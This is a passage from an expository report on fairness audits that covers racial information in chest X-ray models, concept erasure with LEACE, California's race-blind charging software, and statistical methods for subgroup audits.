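Sutariya and Petersen then tried to reduce the remaining racial information. Blacking out everything except the area around the lungs lowered the probe's AUC at the second hospital from 0.62 to 0.57, but it also lowered the diagnostic AUC there from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the probe's AUC to 0.59 and left the diagnostic AUC almost unchanged at 0.738. They therefore recommend cropping, although it did not reduce the racial information at the hospital that supplied the training data. Blacking out removed more racial information than any other method they tried, but the average racial difference in diagnostic AUC at the second hospital barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079.

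Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found a similar mismatch between race representation and fairness in Rad-DINO, a much larger model. Rad-DINO is a foundation model, trained on many images for general use rather than for a single diagnosis. Its output represents race strongly, with an AUC of about 0.89 for Black patients. When they added a small network and trained it on eight diagnoses, the AUC fell to 0.81. They also built diagnostic models from different layers of Rad-DINO. The early layers represented race most weakly, yet models built on them had some of the largest differences in performance between groups. Models built on evenly spaced layers, which represented race strongly, also had large differences. They conclude that the strength of the representation is a poor guide to fairness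 and that developers have to measure performance in each group directly.

Testing whether a model uses an attribute is harder, because nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray and leave everything else the same. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an indirect test. The test ranks regions of the image by their importance to three models: the one under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and a diagnostic model trained on balanced data. If the audited model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute predictor's more than would be expected from the balanced model's ranking. The experiments tested for reliance on sex, using images that included chest X-rays and brain scans. Race may be a more difficult case, since nearly every part of a chest X-ray reveals it. Two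 models can also depend on the same region for different reasons.

### Equal AUCs and unequal error rates

An auditor can check whether a model's errors differ by race without knowing how the model works. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did this for 299 chest X-ray models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They started with 23 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They had trained 22 of them in various ways and left one with random weights. For each encoder, they fitted a logistic regression for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each resulting model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

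Two of the study's datasets record race, one from a hospital in Boston and one from Stanford. None of the 299 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But the false positive rate, which is how often a model flags an image that lacks the finding, differed significantly by race in 259 models at the Boston hospital and 140 at Stanford. The study also tested 117 models built on publicly available encoders. In the typical one, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest false positives was 12 per 100 images in Boston and 6 per 100 at Stanford.

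The AUC may not show such a gap because it depends only on how a model ranks patients with the finding against those without it in the same group. In the invented example below, everyone in group B scores 0.2 lower than the corresponding person in group A, and the threshold is 0.55.

| | Scores with the finding | Scores without it | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
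| Group B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each group has 16 possible pairs of one person who has the finding and one who does not. In both groups, the person with the finding scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.81. Subtracting 0.2 from every score in a group cannot change the order within it, but it changes who is above the threshold. The model gives fewer false alarms in group B but also misses more disease there.

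The real models mostly followed this pattern. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the 117 models typically flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' images that lacked the finding, compared with 28% of White patients' images. They also detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. The lower false positive rate for Hispanic patients therefore did not mean the models worked better for them.

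Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that the racial gap lies in the threshold and not in the ranking. The gap in the threshold is well supported, but the absence of a gap in ranking is less certain, because some differences may have been too small for the study to detect. The typical racial difference in AUC in the Boston data was 0.060, and a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models tested. When the researchers deliberately worsened the scores of the smallest group, producing a typical AUC difference of 0.078, their test detected the change only 64% of the time. False positive rates are easier to compare because most images do not show any given finding, which leaves more data for estimating them.

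The significant gaps in false positives are unlikely to be an artefact of repeated X-rays of the same people, because the researchers resampled whole patients. They checked this method by shuffling the race labels at random among patients, after which a valid test should find a gap about 5% of the time. Their test found one 5.2% of the time, while a test that treated every image as independent found one 52% of the time.

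The researchers also tested whether the encoders' training caused the racial gap in false positives. Some encoders had learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The researchers trained one version on reports with ages written in digits and terms for race and sex deleted, and another on reports with an added sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age band. The typical gap was 0.092 with the deletions and 0.102 with the added sentence, and neither change had a significant effect in direct comparisons with the original reports. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not help either (0.096).

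Even the encoder with random weights had a gap of 0.093, so the gap does not depend on an encoder that has learned about race. The logistic regression fitted on top could still have learned patterns related to race, because random weights preserve much of the information in an image.

A gap in false positives also does not prove that the models use race. Patients without a particular finding may have other illnesses that raise their score, and these could be more common in one group. The labels may also contribute to the gap. The researchers counted a finding as absent when the radiologist's report did not mention it, so some false positives may be real disease. Comparing patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view left a significant gap in 88 of the 117 models. Lotfinia and colleagues state that finding such a gap does not establish its cause or show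 that a model is unfair.

They suggest that a hospital examine the threshold before retraining a model. Setting a separate threshold for each race would bring race back into the decision, and the study did not test whether this works. A hospital could instead set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which needs no racial data. They cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease this way.

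### Erasing race from a representation

Developers can also try to remove race from a model's internal numbers. A common method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the smallest linear change to the numbers, measured by squared distance, that gives every group the same average. If h′ is the list of numbers after the change, then

average of h′ in group 1 = average of h′ in group 0

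After erasure, every weighted sum of the numbers has the same average in both groups, so no linear probe can do better than guessing on the data used to fit the eraser. Non-linear patterns can survive. For example, if a number is always 0 in one group and is −1 or 1 equally often in the other, its average is 0 in both groups, but its square reveals the group.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase race, sex and age together from the output of two foundation models for 15,000 patients in the Stanford data. They trained diagnostic models before and after the erasure and measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model classifies patients with disease as healthy. In the table, the Black–White gap is the rate for Black patients minus the rate for White patients, and the age gap compares patients under 40 with the largest age group.

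| | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for race, linear probe | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.54 |
| AUC for race, small neural network | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| AUC for sex, small neural network | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| Black–White gap in underdiagnosis | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |
| Age gap in underdiagnosis | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |

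After erasure, a linear probe could recover almost no information about race, but a small neural network could still recover some, and it could recover sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly. Erasure also made diagnosis slightly worse, lowering AUC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

The benefit for Black patients is uncertain. The gap in underdiagnosis halved with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap hardly changed. Because Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once, any improvement could also have come from removing age. The age gap clearly narrowed, but the BiomedCLIP model went from underdiagnosing patients aged 80 and over less often than the largest age group to underdiagnosing them more often.

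Part of the cost of erasure is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove for linear methods. Suppose a share p₁ of group 1 and p₀ of group 0 have the disease, and that a score averages m₁ for ill people and m₀ for healthy people, whatever their group. The average score is then p₁m₁ + (1 − p₁)m₀ in group 1 and p₀m₁ + (1 − p₀)m₀ in group 0, and subtracting one from the other gives

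difference between the groups = (p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 are ill, and the score averages 0.8 for ill people and 0.2 for healthy ones in both groups. The group averages are then 0.38 and 0.26, and LEACE has to remove the difference of 0.12. It can't change the illness rates p₁ and p₀. To remove the difference while giving equally ill people in the two groups the same average score, it must make m₁ equal to m₀, and then ill people no longer score higher on average than healthy ones. If the score keeps some diagnostic value, equally ill people in the two groups must get different average scores. This resembles the conflict between independence and separation in the first section, with averages in place of whole distributions.

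He and colleagues tested the problem on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the attribute to hide. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two are strongly associated. LEACE made the diagnosis less accurate, and a model could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They then changed the method to equalise the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without revealing much more about the tube. In their version, the overall averages can still differ, but only because of the disease. Fitting it requires data on both the diagnosis and the attribute. Race is usually much less closely tied to a diagnosis than a chest tube is to a collapsed lung, which may be why erasure reduced the performance of Askari and Golnari's models so little.

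Developers apply erasure to a finished representation, whereas in adversarial training they penalise the network during training whenever a second model can predict the attribute from its internal numbers. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared this and other ways of retraining a chest X-ray network with swapping only its final layer for a set of decision trees, which takes much less computation. The swap reduced differences by sex, age and race about as well as the other methods or better, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved. It is not designed to hide race, so a model's errors can become more equal across groups even if its internal numbers still reveal the patient's race.

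## Police reports with race removed for prosecutors

California uses software to hide race from prosecutors, much as the methods in the previous section are meant to hide it from a model. When police send a case to a district attorney's office, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect, based largely on the police report. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to make a first decision from a version of the report without race-related information, a procedure called race-blind charging. The legislature passed the law unanimously in 2022 to reduce unconscious bias and increase public confidence in charging decisions.

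### Two decisions on each case

According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a ruling on whether the state must reimburse local governments, the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove only the direct means of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses. In practice, these are race and ethnicity, names, and skin colour. Offices have to remove them only from the narrative, where officers describe what happened.

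A prosecutor who does not know the redacted facts first reads the edited narrative and decides whether to charge the suspect. The same prosecutor then reads the full report, looks at any photographs and video, and makes the actual charging decision, including which crimes to charge. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) describes the first step as a "gate-keeping and recording function". If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why. In Yolo County, whose system was the model for the law, the office checks that these explanations are race-neutral, according to Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021).

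Offices may exempt some kinds of cases. The law's text on the legal site Counsel Stack lists homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence, gang crimes and fights recorded on video, among others. It also lists hate crimes, where race can be part of the offence.

### What the software removes and keeps

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe and test bc2, a free program they developed. Their evaluation is therefore not independent. Half of California's 58 counties use bc2, and prosecutors used it for race-blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

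The program first converts the report, which may be a scan or handwritten, into text. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the narrative and, in a separate step, replaces race-related details with labels. Besides the details the law requires it to remove, bc2 removes hair colour, hairstyle, eye colour, addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses and landmarks. People get numbered labels such as Victim 1, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. If a report describes a Black man in a black jacket, the program removes the man's race but keeps the colour of the jacket.

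The redaction leaves in clothing, vehicles, dates, the alleged offence and people's sex. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), who tested an earlier version in *Blind Justice*, explain that a victim's sex can help a prosecutor judge whether both people started a fight.

### How often bc2 misses something

Walia and colleagues filed 819 public records requests and obtained 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. To count missed redactions, they used 1,067 reports that had narratives of at least 250 words and no earlier redactions. They used a more capable language model, GPT-5.5, to search the output for missed redactions because reading every report by hand after each software change would have taken too long. A single missed name in a long narrative counted as a failure.

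Before redaction, 98.2% of the narratives contained at least one detail that California requires offices to hide. After redaction, 3.3% still did. The figure was 6.7% when places, which bc2 also tries to remove, were counted as well.

Two language models can miss the same errors, so a person also checked 103 reports, and the researchers used the results to correct their estimates statistically. But only 25 of the 103 had 250 words or more. At a failure rate of 3.3%, about one of those 25 would fail, which is little evidence on which to base a correction. The researchers also used the test reports to improve bc2, whose first version had failed on 30.0% of them, partly because it missed abbreviations such as B/M for "Black male". They acknowledge that testing the improved version on the same reports may overstate its performance.

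Prosecutors reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed in 2025. That figure is probably too low, because it appears to count no failures in Los Angeles County, which supplied more than half the cases but no breakdown of what went wrong. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. It varies by county, from almost zero in San Luis Obispo to nearly 4% in Contra Costa, perhaps because some offices report more carefully. Prosecutors most often abandoned a race-blind review because they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, not because of a software error.

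### Guessing race from what remains

A report with no names or descriptions can still reveal race, as vital signs and X-rays can. Walia and colleagues measured this on 1,445 reports, each with a single arrestee whose race was recorded. Of these arrestees, 54.7% were White and 36.1% were Black. Another language model, Grok 4.3, scored how strongly each kind of clue suggested that the arrestee was not White. The clues included names, neighbourhoods, clothing, cars and ways of speaking. A logistic regression then predicted race from the scores. To imitate redaction, the researchers deleted the scores for the kinds of clue that redaction would hide and fitted the regression again.

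They calculated the AUC for telling non-White from White arrestees within each county, because prosecutors always know which county they work in.

| Information available to the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| Without the details California requires offices to hide | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| Without the details bc2 targets | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
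| Baseline: mainly county demographics and alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The baseline represents what a prosecutor has to know. Redactions that meet the state's requirements leave the AUC 0.173 above that baseline, and bc2's additional redactions remove about 43% of the excess. Most of the improvement probably comes from redacting locations, since nearly every original narrative mentioned a location, while fewer than a quarter described anyone's hair, eyes or skin. Walia and colleagues suggest that California consider requiring offices to redact locations too.

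These figures assume perfect redaction, because the researchers deleted scores instead of testing the text that bc2 produced. Grok also scored the original narratives, so a name could have influenced its score for clothing and made the redacted versions seem more revealing than they are. But an experienced prosecutor might recognise local clues that a language model would miss. The baseline may also be unusually low, because the researchers had mainly requested assault reports and the alleged offence therefore varied less than in an ordinary caseload.

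Only the 2021 study, not the 2026 one, tested human guesses. It used about 400 cases from a pilot in San Francisco. A member of the research team read the redacted reports and guessed whether a Black suspect was involved. The reader's AUC was 0.65 when rating one report at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two. A model given only the alleged offence reached 0.63, and a model given every detail except race itself reached 0.92.

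The Harvard Computational Policy Lab, which developed the redaction, describes it on its project page, *Blind charging*, as close to the theoretical limit. That is reasonable for the human result, but a model reached 0.75 on the same redacted reports, so the reports still contained clues to race that the human reader missed.

### Useful detail and clues to race

Walia and colleagues try to remove as much information about race as possible while keeping as much of everything else as possible, because deleting the whole report would hide race but leave the prosecutor nothing to judge. The alleged offence has to stay, even if it is correlated with race. They would also keep a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, because prosecutors should see the evidence in its original form. The program translates foreign languages into English but marks the passage as a translation, which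 is itself a clue to race.

Prosecutors may also assume a suspect's race when the report omits it. Walia and colleagues warn that if most suspects in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may imagine every suspect as a member of that group and treat everyone more harshly. Hospitals that dropped the race term from the kidney equation similarly gave every patient the same group's value, but they used the "White/other" value.

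### Effects on charging decisions

There is little evidence so far that race-blind review changes whom prosecutors charge. In the San Francisco pilot, they charged 57% of the cases they had first reviewed blind and 52% of the others. After adjustment for the offence, the suspect's history, the prosecutor and other factors, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with blind review (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Before adjustment, prosecutors charged Black suspects less often with blind review (52% against 56%) and Hispanic suspects more often (68% against 51%), but neither difference was significant after adjustment. With so few cases, the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. It was also not a proper randomised trial, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

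The pilot may have had little bias to remove. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examined six years of the office's earlier decisions and found no significant differences in charging by race after adjustment. They also cite *Race and Class* (Robertson, Baughman and Wright, 2019), an experiment that randomly varied the suspect's race in invented cases and found no racial bias in prosecutors' charging decisions. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that Yolo County also found no significant racial difference in its data.

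Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that found prosecutors' initial charging decisions were the main source of the gap between Black and White defendants' sentences. Charges with mandatory minimum sentences mattered most. California's blind review would not prevent this, because prosecutors choose the specific charges after reading the full report.

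In the pilot, prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 blind decisions after reading the full report, including 95 from charging to dismissing. New evidence may have justified every reversal, but the prosecutors learned the suspect's race at the same time, so the counts alone cannot separate the effect of race from that of the evidence.

A larger trial should give a clearer answer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if blind review removed most of a 2.75-percentage-point gap. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had ended, but did not report its results.

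Poggio reports that offices using the lab's software spend about 20% more time on cases with a blind review. San Francisco, where the pilot took place, had not introduced the procedure by mid-2025, and its district attorney said doing so would cost another $1.4 million.

### Disparities that begin before the report

Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal drugs. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 40 of the carriers there, but only 10 in the second. A prosecutor who cannot see race or address charges half of those arrested in each neighbourhood, which is 20 people in the first and 5 in the second. The prosecutor treats both groups equally, but drug carriers in the first neighbourhood are still four times as likely to be charged. Public defenders raised this objection with Poggio, and Chohlas-Wood, who helped develop the software, agreed that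 blind charging will not address disparities in arrests.

Officers' word choices can also carry bias. If an officer calls one suspect "aggressive" and another "upset" for the same behaviour, those words remain after redaction. This resembles the problem of a biased label, since the prosecutor, like the model, has only the institution's own account. It is particularly serious for offences against the police. *Black San Diegans 9 times likelier to be charged* (Hyson, 2026) reports on a racial disparity in cases where resisting an officer is the only charge. In such cases, the main evidence may be a report by the officer the suspect allegedly resisted.

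Race also affects the prosecutor's decision through relevant facts in the file. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) uses charging to distinguish two comparisons. One changes only the signs of race in a file, such as the name, while the other also lets the place of arrest and the prior record differ as they do between real groups. The paper argues that both measure well-defined effects of race. Redacting names addresses only the first effect, so the prosecutor may still see a long record that partly reflects years of heavier policing.

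A prosecutor who knows a suspect's race could try to compensate. Poggio reports that some public defenders want prosecutors to do so by treating race as a mitigating factor. The American Society of Criminology (2026) summarises a study's conclusion that prosecutors can correct inequalities in their caseload only if they look beyond the individual file. Blind review makes such corrections harder at the first stage, although prosecutors can still make them at the second. Whether they should is a political and legal question, and opponents could reasonably call such corrections unequal treatment.

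### How charging differs from estimating kidney function

The 2021 kidney equation has three inputs, and researchers could check how much each reveals about race. Police narratives in the 2026 dataset range from 3 to 15,516 words, and any word or combination of words might reveal race. Developers can remove the categories they think of and test what remains, but they cannot list every proxy in advance.

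Kidney function estimates can also be checked against measured GFR, which is the correct answer or close to it. That comparison showed that removing the race term made estimates for Black patients too low, and by how much. Charging decisions have no comparable measurement, and two careful prosecutors may disagree about a minor theft without either making a factual mistake. An evaluation can therefore show that blind review changed charging rates, but not whether the new rates are closer to the right ones.

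Later events are also less useful for checking a charging decision than for checking an eGFR. A doctor who doubts an eGFR can order a cystatin C test or track the patient's kidney function over time. If a prosecutor declines a case, it usually ends there, and nobody learns whether a jury would have convicted. If the prosecutor files charges, the outcome depends on lawyers, judges and jurors who can usually see the defendant's race.

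An auditor can at least compare the blind decision with the final one. If prosecutors changed "do not charge" to "charge" more often for Black suspects than for White suspects, the office would have a reason to examine those files. This comparison requires data on suspects' race, which, according to the Commission on State Mandates, counties must keep for cases where the decision changed or the blind review failed. To calculate how often decisions change in each group, an auditor would also need the suspects' race in cases where the decision stayed the same.

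## How a subgroup audit finds the disparity that remains

A subgroup audit tests a model's errors, and the decisions that follow from them, separately for each group. It can find disparities that a list of the model's inputs would not show, but it can also miss them. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor tested the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. They ran an audit on simulated patients whose true disparities they knew, to find out when each part of it stops working.

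### The decision and its threshold

An audit starts with the decision the model informs. The auditor needs to know who sees the score, what they do at each threshold, and whom each kind of error harms. One kidney function estimate informs several decisions, including a diagnosis at 60 and the start of transplant waiting time at 20, and the same bias affects different patients at each threshold.

The harm from an error also depends on the tool. For an alert that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Roy and colleagues would compare how many cases it misses in each group at a fixed rate of alarms, citing evidence that each hour's delay in effective treatment lowers survival in septic shock by nearly 8%. False alarms from a score that predicts death in hospital can also do serious harm, because doctors may prematurely discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient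 who would have survived.

An auditor who skips this step may measure something largely irrelevant to the decision. For example, an auditor who compared only the AUCs of the chest X-ray models would have missed the racial gap in false positives at the shared threshold.

### A reference outcome that the model did not shape

The auditor then needs a reference outcome to compare with the model's output. An independent one, such as measured GFR, reveals label bias.

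Once a model is in use, it can also influence the reference it is judged against. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York screen inpatients for malnutrition with a model called MUST-Plus and refer those with high scores to dietitians. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's predictions with dietitians' formal assessments for about 49,600 patients. A dietitian's assessment is a sensible reference, but the model helped decide whom the dietitians saw. If patients with low scores were less likely to get a full assessment, the records will miss some of their malnutrition, and the model will look better at ruling it out than it is. A hospital could check this by having dietitians assess a random sample of low-scoring patients from each group.

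### Comparing errors by group

Once the decision and the reference are settled, the auditor compares the average error, calibration, false negatives and false positives in each group. The average error reveals a shift that affects a whole group, provided the auditor keeps the plus and minus signs. Calibration at different levels of risk reveals errors that cancel out on average. False negatives at the threshold are people who miss out on care, and false positives are people who get it unnecessarily. No single measure is enough, as the disagreement between bias and P30 for the kidney equation showed.

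The malnutrition model ranked patients about equally well in both racial groups, but its calibration differed. Liou and colleagues described calibration with a line:

log-odds of malnutrition = α + β × (predicted log-odds)

For a perfectly calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1. They found an α of −1.07 and a β of 1.43 for Black patients, and −1.17 and 1.29 for White patients. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the line puts the actual risk at about 26% for Black patients and 24% for White patients. At a prediction of 80%, the actual risks are about 71% and 65%. The model overestimated risk in both groups. The racial difference was statistically significant but modest. The difference between the sexes was larger, with a prediction of 50% corresponding to an actual risk of about 18% for women and 29% for men.

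Liou and colleagues then corrected the predictions by refitting this line, a method called logistic recalibration, and tested the result on later patients. Calibration improved for both races and both sexes, but the share of malnourished patients whom the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%. The correction had lowered most predictions, and the threshold apparently was not lowered to match. An auditor who checked only calibration would have called the correction a success, but the hospital would have missed far more malnutrition until it chose a new threshold.

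Roy and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their simulations. They measured the gap in error rates as the difference between groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 test runs, while recalibrating each group separately narrowed it in only 19.

### Comparing the old, dropped and refitted models

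The auditor next runs the old model, the version with race dropped and the refitted version on the same patients. This comparison can show harm caused by removing race. Testing only the 2021 kidney equation would not have shown that the gap in bias was smaller with the race term. Using the same patients for every version also rules out differences between patients as the cause of different results.

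Counting the people in each group whose decisions differ between versions is also useful, since the overall AUC can hide large shifts, as it did in the breast cancer study.

Some models never used race, so there is no old version to compare them with. The auditor can fit a version with race just for the comparison, not for use on patients. If both versions make nearly the same predictions, either race adds little to the other inputs or those inputs already reveal it.

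To check for proxies, the auditor trains a second model to predict race from the audited model's inputs. If the second model predicts race poorly, race probably makes little difference to the outcome once the other inputs are known. If it predicts race well, the audited model may be adjusting for race through proxies. Near-perfect prediction suggests that the inputs contain a hidden copy of race, such as a stored eGFR from the 2009 equation.

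The second model should have access to every input, not just suspected proxies. Roy and colleagues tested a narrower method, which takes a list of suspected proxies, shifts their values towards the reference group's average and checks whether the disparity shrinks. In controlled tests, it correctly identified the source of the disparity in all 144 cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list, it failed to recognise any of the 48 disparities that came from the model, and its output gave no sign of the failure.

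### Following decisions after deployment

A better estimate may not change anyone's care, as with referrals at Stanford. Only data on later decisions can show this. A model can also become less accurate as the patients or the records change. Liou and colleagues suggest that such a change may explain why the malnutrition model overestimated risk.

Hospitals can watch for gradual change with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each month, the auditor takes the gap in error rates between two groups, subtracts the expected gap and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Suppose the expected gap is 5 percentage points, the allowance is 1 and the alarm limit is 5. Gaps of 7, 8 and 9 points in three successive months bring the total to 1, 3 and 6, which triggers the alarm in the third month.

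The limit is hard to choose. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which patients happened to be in the simulated cohort than on the disease. A limit that worked for one cohort did not reliably work for another, so a hospital should set its own limit using data from a period when the model was stable.

### How many people an audit needs

The uncertainty in an average error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With 579 Black participants, the 95% confidence interval for the 2021 kidney equation's bias extended about 1.9 ml/min on either side of the estimate of 3.6. With a tenth as many participants, it would extend about

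1.9 × √(579/58) = 6.0

The interval would then run from −2.4 to 9.6. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor might report no significant bias. A study with 58 Black participants would have about a one in five chance of detecting a true bias of 3.6. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 330 Black participants.

The 7.6 ml/min difference in bias between Black and non-Black participants would be easier to detect. It would be statistically significant even with 58 Black participants, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14 ml/min.

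An audit report should therefore state the smallest disparity that the audit had a good chance of detecting. With 58 people, the smallest bias that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, the usual standard, is about 8.6 ml/min, which is larger than the bias of any equation in the kidney comparison. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, the number of diseases in which a disparity was significant correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest detectable disparity (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its size alone (0.56).

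Estimating a false negative rate takes a larger sample, because only patients who have the disease count toward it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 Black patients have a disease and a model finds 80% of them. The false negative rate is 20%, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points on either side. If the model also flags 20% of the 950 healthy patients, the false positive rate is also 20%, but its interval extends only about 2.5 points on either side.

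Samples shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. If half of the 579 Black participants were women and a quarter of those women were over 65, there would be about 72 older Black women, and the interval for their bias would extend 5.4 ml/min each way. An audit by race alone could miss a large error in this group. If the equation were wrong by 8 ml/min for these women and right for everyone else, the average error for all Black participants would be only about 1 ml/min, well within the uncertainty.

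Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations. If the model treats them all equally and the tests are independent, there is still a 71% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Roy and colleagues chose three combinations in advance and corrected for the number of tests. An auditor can still look at the other combinations, but should confirm any gap there in new data.

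### Unequal results from an accurate model

Even a gap too large to be chance may not mean the model's predictions are inaccurate, because accurate predictions can produce unequal error rates, as in lung cancer screening. In the invented example below, illness depends only on symptoms, and the model assigns everyone the correct risk, which is 10% with mild symptoms and 60% with severe ones. It flags everyone with severe symptoms.

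| | Mild | Severe | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 350 | 300 (86% of the ill) | 200 (31% of the healthy) |
| Group B | 900 | 100 | 150 | 60 (40% of the ill) | 40 (5% of the healthy) |

The model misses 14% of ill people in group A and 60% in group B, even though any two people with the same symptoms get the same, correct score. The rates differ because most ill people in group B have mild symptoms.

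Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check for this. The auditor reweights the whole population to have the same mix of symptoms as group B, then compares the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in group B. Each person's weight is the probability that someone with their symptoms belongs to group B, which is 900/1,400 for mild symptoms and 100/600 for severe ones. The weighted population has 90 ill people with mild symptoms and 60 with severe ones, so the model finds 40% of the illness, the same as in group B, which means the difference in symptoms explains the whole gap.

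If part of the gap had remained, people with the same symptoms but from different groups would have had different risks, and the model would have lacked information that group membership supplies. Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial groups when the models predicted high income, but generally not when they predicted public health insurance. Adding race to the insurance models improved predictions for nearly every group.

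A model can also have equal error rates across groups and still give wrong probabilities, as in the invented example of emergency admissions. The auditor can check for this by testing for sufficiency, which means comparing the outcomes of people with the same score instead of the same symptoms. Neither comparison is reliable if the label is biased. If the data leave out some kinds of patients, the auditor also has to make assumptions about who is missing and why.

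Pfohl and colleagues recommend using knowledge of why the groups differ to choose what to control for, and reporting the weighted results alongside the unweighted ones. Weighting can make a bad model look fair. Suppose the model in the example wrongly gave everyone with mild symptoms a risk of 30%. It would overestimate risk by an average of 18 percentage points in group B and 10 in group A. Reweighting by symptoms would remove this difference, even though the model caused it. An auditor should therefore check that the model fits the data before using weights to explain a gap.

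The method is also uninformative when the inputs nearly reveal race, as chest X-rays do. Controlling for the inputs is then nearly the same as controlling for race, so they will appear to explain any gap.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Auditors commonly estimate unrecorded race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

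P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of this product over all races)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that 4 of every 10,000 Black people in the country live in a certain neighbourhood, compared with 1 of every 10,000 White people. The odds that someone with this surname who lives there is Black are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.6 to 0.6, which is a 73% chance. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong if relatives live near each other. Auditors often assign each person to the most likely group, which here is Black.

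In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. They took the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. But of all the voters who had described themselves as Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and labelled 32% as White.

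Wrong labels mix the groups together, which shrinks the measured gap between them. By stated race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their stated race. The voters labelled Black, about a fifth of whom were White, then averaged $2.08 more than the true White average. The voters labelled White, who included many Black voters, averaged $0.37 more than it. The gap between the labelled groups was therefore $1.71, so mixing alone had reduced it by more than a third.

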